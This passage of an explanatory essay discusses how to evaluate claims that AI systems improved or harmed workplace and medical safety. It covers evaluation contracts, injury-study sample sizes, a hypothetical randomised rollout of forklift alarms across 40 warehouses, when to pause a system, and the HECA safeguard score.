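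The lawsuits over the two strokes might eventually produce such evidence. One suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential. The FDA has also lost some of its capacity to investigate. Former employees told Reuters that the agency's specialists used to try to "break" the AI in medical devices, but about 15 of the 40 people in their unit were laid off or left in 2025.

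Proof that AI caused one stroke would not show that TruDi became more dangerous overall, because the same software might have helped other surgeons avoid an artery, and nobody reports an operation that goes well. But if investigators knew how the AI caused the stroke, they would know where else to look. For example, if the error occurred only with a certain type of scan, hospitals could find every operation that used such a scan, including unreported ones, and count how many went wrong.

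## What would count as credible evidence

"AI halved our injuries" and "AI is hurting patients" are both too vague to check. A claim that AI improved or worsened safety should specify the system and its version, the harm, the exposure, the comparison and the setting. The table gives these details for two invented claims, one of benefit and one of harm.

| Part of the claim | A claim of benefit | A claim of harm |
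|---|---|---|
| System and version | Forklift-lane cameras, software version 4.2, with alerts on | Second-generation shelf-moving robots, with targets raised to 300 items an hour |
| Harm | Recordable injuries involving vehicles | Strains leading to days off or light duty |
| Exposure | Hours worked | Hours worked |
| Comparison | Similar warehouses where the cameras ran silently in the same months | Similar warehouses still waiting for robots |
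| Setting | 20 American food warehouses, 2027 | 12 American clothing warehouses, 2027 |

The claim also needs a result with its range of uncertainty. The description of the system should cover how managers use it, since a higher work target may cause more strains than the robots do.

Few of the claims examined so far would meet the standard for credible evidence. Samsara's claim lacks a comparison, the case against TruDi lacks a measure of exposure, and Pie's claim doesn't specify a product or a particular harm.

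### The evaluation contract

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often treat data collected for monitoring or legal compliance as if they had been designed for comparing systems. It proposes an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. An evaluator starts with the claim or decision and then works out what evidence it needs, instead of starting with whatever data exist.

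The contract is meant to catch four kinds of mismatch.

A construct mismatch occurs when someone counts one thing and uses it to support a claim about another. Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, which are occasions when the self-driving system shut off or a human driver took over. A company could lower its rate by choosing easier roads, without making its cars any safer. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's own activity, not as comparisons between companies.

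An exposure mismatch occurs when a comparison leaves out the opportunities for harm, or when those opportunities differ between the groups, as when critics count Tesla crashes without adjusting for miles driven.

A domain mismatch occurs when somebody applies a result outside the conditions that produced it. Waymo's injury rate on city streets, for example, can't support a claim about freeways.

The last mismatch concerns who collects the data and controls access to them. Tesla's five-second rule for attributing crashes to its software is an example. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator often has the best data and the strongest interest in the answer. They would still include operators, because outsiders may have no other source of mileage or logs. They recommend that operators disclose their definitions and methods, and that outsiders audit or repeat the analysis where they can.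 The RAVE checklist has more detailed requirements for driverless cars.

The contract also has to come early, because a company that doesn't record exposure from the first day may never be able to reconstruct it.

Lin and colleagues call their proposal conceptual, and they develop it from driving alone. It doesn't set a minimum amount of data, so a firm could match its construct, exposure, domain and data capture perfectly and still be comparing eight injuries with four, too few to rule out chance.

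### How many injuries a study needs

The amount of data needed depends mainly on the size of the change. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives a convenient approximation, taken from the statistician Gerald van Belle, that uses square roots. The random variation in an injury count grows with the count, but the square root of a count has a variance of about 1/4 whether the expected number is 20 or 2,000. The difference between two such square roots therefore has a variance of about 1/2.

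Suppose a firm expects *B* injuries before it installs an AI system and *R* × *B* afterwards, over the same number of hours. For a halving, *R* is 0.5. The firm wants an 80 percent chance of getting a p-value below 0.05 if the change is real, which statisticians call 80 percent power. For that, the true difference between the square roots must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. Solving for *B* gives

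*B* = 3.92 ÷ (1 − √*R*)²

Columbia University rounds the 3.92 up to 4. For a halving, *B* is 3.92 ÷ (1 − √0.5)², or about 46. The table converts this and other results into hours worked at a TRIR of 4, the starting rate at the site whose injuries fell from eight to four.

| True change | Injuries needed beforehand | Hours worked beforehand | Full-time workers for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 46 | 2.3 million | 1,150 |
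| 30% fall | 147 | 7.4 million | 3,700 |
| 20% fall | 352 | 17.6 million | 8,800 |
| 10% fall | 1,490 | 74 million | 37,000 |
| 20% rise | 430 | 21.5 million | 10,800 |
| Doubling | 23 | 1.2 million | 575 |

The firm needs data covering as many working hours after the change as before it. Its 200-worker site would need nearly six years of data on each side of the change to detect a halving of injuries, and 44 years on each side to detect a 20 percent fall. Testing a critic's claim that robots raised injuries by a fifth takes even more data than testing a vendor's claim that cameras cut them by a fifth.

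Even with this much data, a study would miss a real change of the stated size one time in five. Columbia University warns that sample-size calculations are rough guides and that "the ballpark is large".

Adding a comparison group increases the amount of data needed. In a difference-in-differences study with two groups of equal size, the estimate depends on four counts instead of two, and the variance doubles. Each group then needs twice the hours, so the whole study needs four times as many. To detect a 20 percent fall, the study needs about 17,600 workers with the AI and as many without it, for a year before and a year after. The before-and-after study needs less data because it assumes that nothing else changed, and more data of the same kind can't make that assumption true.

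### A trial in 40 warehouses

Few employers could afford a study that large, but a large warehouse company could get a useful answer from a random rollout. Suppose it has 40 warehouses with 500 full-time workers each and a TRIR of 4, or about 800 recordable injuries a year. One in five of these, or 160, involves a vehicle. The company plans to install AI cameras that sound an alarm when a person and a forklift get too close.

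The company installs the cameras everywhere before the trial starts and runs them silently for six months. It then sorts the warehouses into four groups of ten, balanced for size and past injury rate, and draws lots for the order in which the groups get the alarms. A new group gets them every six months. The trial lasts 30 months, and for 18 months some warehouses have alarms while others do not yet.

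*Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* recommends that sites ideally not know their starting date in advance. A manager who knows the alarms arrive in March might put off repainting the walkways until then, and researchers would attribute any benefit of the repainting to the alarms. But managers need some notice to train supervisors, so a few weeks seems a sensible compromise.

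Before switching on the alarms, the company publishes the software version, the outcomes it will measure and how it will analyze them. The main outcome is recordable injuries involving vehicles per hour worked, with the hours taken from payroll. Total recordable injuries would be a poor main outcome. If the alarms halved vehicle injuries and changed nothing else, the total would fall by only 10 percent, which a trial of this size probably couldn't detect. The company still has to report the total, because the alarms might startle drivers into dropping loads or braking too hard.

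By a rough calculation, the trial has nearly a 90 percent chance of detecting a halving of vehicle injuries and an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of about 22 percent in all recordable injuries. Both figures account for trends that all the warehouses share, but not for local changes that make their injury rates diverge, so the real trial would be somewhat less sensitive.

The company reports lost-time, light-duty and first-aid cases separately, to avoid the ambiguity in Amazon's lost-time figures. It also gets workers' compensation claims directly from the insurer. Workers can be discouraged from filing claims too, but a site manager can't reduce the number of claims just by leaving injuries out of the log. Hand cuts from box knives serve as a check, since there is no obvious way that cameras over a forklift lane would prevent them. People who don't know whether the alarms were on classify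 each injury.

Warehouses stay in the analysis under their assigned dates even if a manager turns the alarms off. Dropping them would leave only the sites where people liked the system.

*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to compare the results. The analyst can compare warehouses with and without alarms in the same months, which keeps the benefit of the random draw, or compare each warehouse with its own past, which uses more of the data but depends on adjusting correctly for time. Most analyses combine the two. The paper cites advice to report the same-month comparison separately as well, because if it differs from the combined result, a changing trend may have distorted the combined result.

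The outcomes are most useful together.

| Result with the alarms on | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Vehicle injuries and claims fall, cuts don't | The alarms prevented injuries |
| Vehicle injuries and cuts fall by similar amounts | Closer supervision arrived with the alarms, or workers reported less |
| Logged injuries fall, claims don't | The log is missing more injuries |
| Lost-time cases fall, light-duty cases rise | Injuries became milder, or managers reassigned more of the injured |
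| First-aid cases rise, lost-time cases and claims don't | People noticed or reported more small injuries |
| Vehicle injuries and claims rise, cuts don't | The alarms caused injuries |

The company can't choose its preferred row afterwards if an outside team holds the plan and the data and has the right to publish.

This is an ambitious trial, but workplace researchers have done comparable work. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of efforts to prevent accidents, including 16 randomised trials and 30 before-and-after studies with a comparison group. *Design, rationale and analysis plan for the Stand Up for Health trial* describes a smaller staggered trial, in which researchers randomly assigned each of 11 contact centres to one of five starting sequences for a health programme.

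### Fast software, delayed benefits and rare disasters

A vendor whose software changes every month might object that a 30-month trial is far too long, because it would test a product that no longer exists. METR's experiments with programmers showed that this is a real problem. But it applies equally to the vendor's own advertisement, which uses last year's fall in injuries as evidence about the current version.

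It is usually better for the company to let the vendor update the software as normal during the trial, and to record every version, than to freeze it, which would deny workers any improvements. The result then describes the camera service over 30 months, which is close to what the next customer will buy.

The company could also release each new version to a random half of the warehouses for a month. Each half would have about 33 recordable injuries, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase of about 80 percent. The trial could miss a smaller increase, so the vendor should also run old recordings through the new version to see whether it misses anything the previous one caught. That check takes only hours, but it doesn't measure the effect on injuries.

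A more serious objection is that the last ten warehouses wait 18 months longer than the first ten for a measure that might save a life. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, consider a random rollout particularly suitable when researchers expect a measure to do more good than harm, because every site eventually gets it. Hargreaves and colleagues are stricter, and say that a delay made mainly for research needs genuine uncertainty about the effect. They find the design most convincing when the organisation was going to introduce the measure in phases anyway.

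The 40-warehouse trial only partly meets that condition. Because the company installs every camera at the start, it can't justify delaying the alarms at some warehouses by saying it couldn't fit all the cameras at once. It might still need two years to train supervisors and coach drivers, in which case a random order is at least as fair as one chosen by head office. If it could train everybody in a month, its only justification would be uncertainty about whether the alarms help. At present that uncertainty is considerable, given how few studies Jetha and colleagues found. An independent committee should check the results during the trial, with rules set in advance for when to turn the alarms on or off at every warehouse.

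A better trial can't answer the objection about rare disasters. Suppose a warehouse has a catastrophic fire once in 1,000 years of operation. Forty warehouses over 30 months provide 100 years of operation, with an expected 0.1 fires. If none occurs, the same calculation as for Waymo's fatal crashes gives an upper limit of three fires per 100 years, which is 30 times the original rate.

Evidence about such events has to come from other sources. Engineers can disconnect a sensor or feed the system false readings, and investigators can reconstruct near misses. These methods can show that a particular failure is possible or that a safeguard stops it. Nobody should advertise that AI cut the risk of a catastrophic fire by 40 percent, because these methods can't support such a claim.

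### Pausing a system and advertising it

An organisation shouldn't need a completed trial before it turns off an AI system. When Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway work zones, it would have been indefensible to wait until enough road workers had been injured to estimate an injury rate.

A company can reasonably stop using a product after a few reports, even if the vendor needs years of data to call it safe, because a decision to pause and a claim about cause have different purposes. Suppose managers suspect a braking fault in their warehouse robots. If the fault is real, running the robots for three more months will injure ten people. If it isn't, pausing them will allow one injury that the robots would have prevented. Pausing therefore leads to fewer expected injuries if the probability of a real fault is above one in 11, or about 9 percent.

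The threshold for pausing a system depends on how much protection would be lost. If the robots would have prevented ten injuries in those three months, managers should pause them only if the fault is more likely than not. A trucking company that turns off its drowsiness alarms because of one bad report may leave drivers asleep at the wheel. A general rule of "when in doubt, switch it off" therefore fails to account for the people the system protects. It also gives competitors, or anyone else who dislikes the product, an easy way to stop its use.

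Pausing a robot function should require less evidence than advertising a safety benefit, provided that the pause is temporary, covers only the suspected function and leads to an investigation. The pause should not then count as evidence of harm. A public claim that the robots injure people is causal and needs the same exposure data and comparison as a vendor's claim that they prevent injuries.

### Measuring safeguards instead of injuries

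Some safety researchers prefer measures that don't depend on injuries having happened. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell's high-energy control assessment, or HECA, is a percentage score for safeguards against life-threatening hazards. A hazard qualifies if it carries more than 1,500 joules of energy, the level above which a serious or fatal injury becomes the most likely result of contact. A "direct control" must target that hazard, bring the energy below the threshold, and work despite human error. A solid barrier can qualify, but a warning sign or a training course can't.

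The idea has good support from older research. Dyreborg and colleagues found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, especially when workers didn't have to decide whether to use them.

When Oguz Erkal and Hallowell introduced the score in 2023, nobody had tested whether it predicted injuries. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues published such a test in June 2026, in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*. They recruited 31 North American construction and utility companies, trained the companies' staff to score work in progress, and collected injury records for the 18 months before the assessments and the four months after. Each additional percentage point on the score was associated with about 3 percent fewer serious or fatal injuries afterwards, though the estimate ranged from almost zero to about 6 percent. At 3 percent per point, a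 company scoring ten points higher would have about a quarter fewer of these injuries. The score had no clear relationship with later TRIR.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion that HECA is a "strong predictor" of serious injuries. The companies had 106 serious or fatal injuries over the 22 months, so only about 19 happened after the assessments if they were spread evenly. Utilities scored higher than contractors and may do different work, but the model for later injuries adjusted for hours worked and not for the type of company. The companies volunteered, and one of the researchers had helped invent the score.

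Two other results are harder to explain. Companies with higher HECA scores had more light-duty cases, and companies with better pre-job safety briefings had more serious injuries. Bayona and colleagues suggest that firms with good briefings may report serious injuries more openly. That's plausible, but if differences in reporting can reverse one result, they could also help produce the other. Bayona and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational.

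HECA would also be a poor test of many AI products. The forklift alarms in the 40-warehouse trial probably wouldn't count as a direct control, because a driver or pedestrian still has to react, so they could prevent injuries without changing the score. Software that stopped the forklift automatically might count. HECA would also miss repetitive strain, such as a picker's sore shoulder, because it involves no sudden release of 1,500 joules, even though strains are among the main harms in the dispute over Amazon's robots.

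People can manipulate the score as well. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell warn that any measure tied to rewards, including theirs, can encourage misreporting. INGAA's *Implementation of Standardized Leading Safety Indicators in Contractor Safety Management Programs* (2024), guidance for the gas pipeline industry, partly avoids this by rating contractors on the quality of their HECA data instead of the score. It treats a set of assessments that all score 100 percent as a possible sign of bad data.

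INGAA recommends that pipeline companies give measures of safety activity twice the weight of injury rates when they choose contractors. But it also accepts that without injury data, organisations wouldn't know whether their efforts produced lasting improvements. It seems right to use the two kinds of measure for different purposes. A site manager can use HECA to decide what to fix this week, and it offers some evidence about disasters too rare to count, but a claim that AI reduced injuries still has to be supported by injury data.

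### What to ask the workers

Researchers in the 40-warehouse trial would survey workers about whether they hear the alarms over the machinery, how many alarms are false, and whether drivers have started taking another route to avoid the cameras. If injuries don't fall, the answers may explain why and help researchers choose a remedy, since alarms that workers can't hear need a different fix from alarms they ignore.

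An anonymous survey can also test whether the injury log is reliable. The company could ask workers at every site, before and after the alarms start, whether they had been hurt in the past three months and whether they reported it. Suppose the share of injured workers who say they reported their injury falls from 60 percent before the alarms to 45 percent afterwards. Recorded injuries would then fall by 25 percent even if just as many people were getting hurt.

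Workers may notice harms that the researchers did not plan to measure, such as supervisors using the video to punish slow walking, and the researchers can add these to the next trial. The survey should ask about pain, stress and fatigue from the start. It measures these harms directly, so it needs a comparison group as much as the injury count does. Workers at the warehouses still waiting for alarms should therefore get the same questions in the same week.
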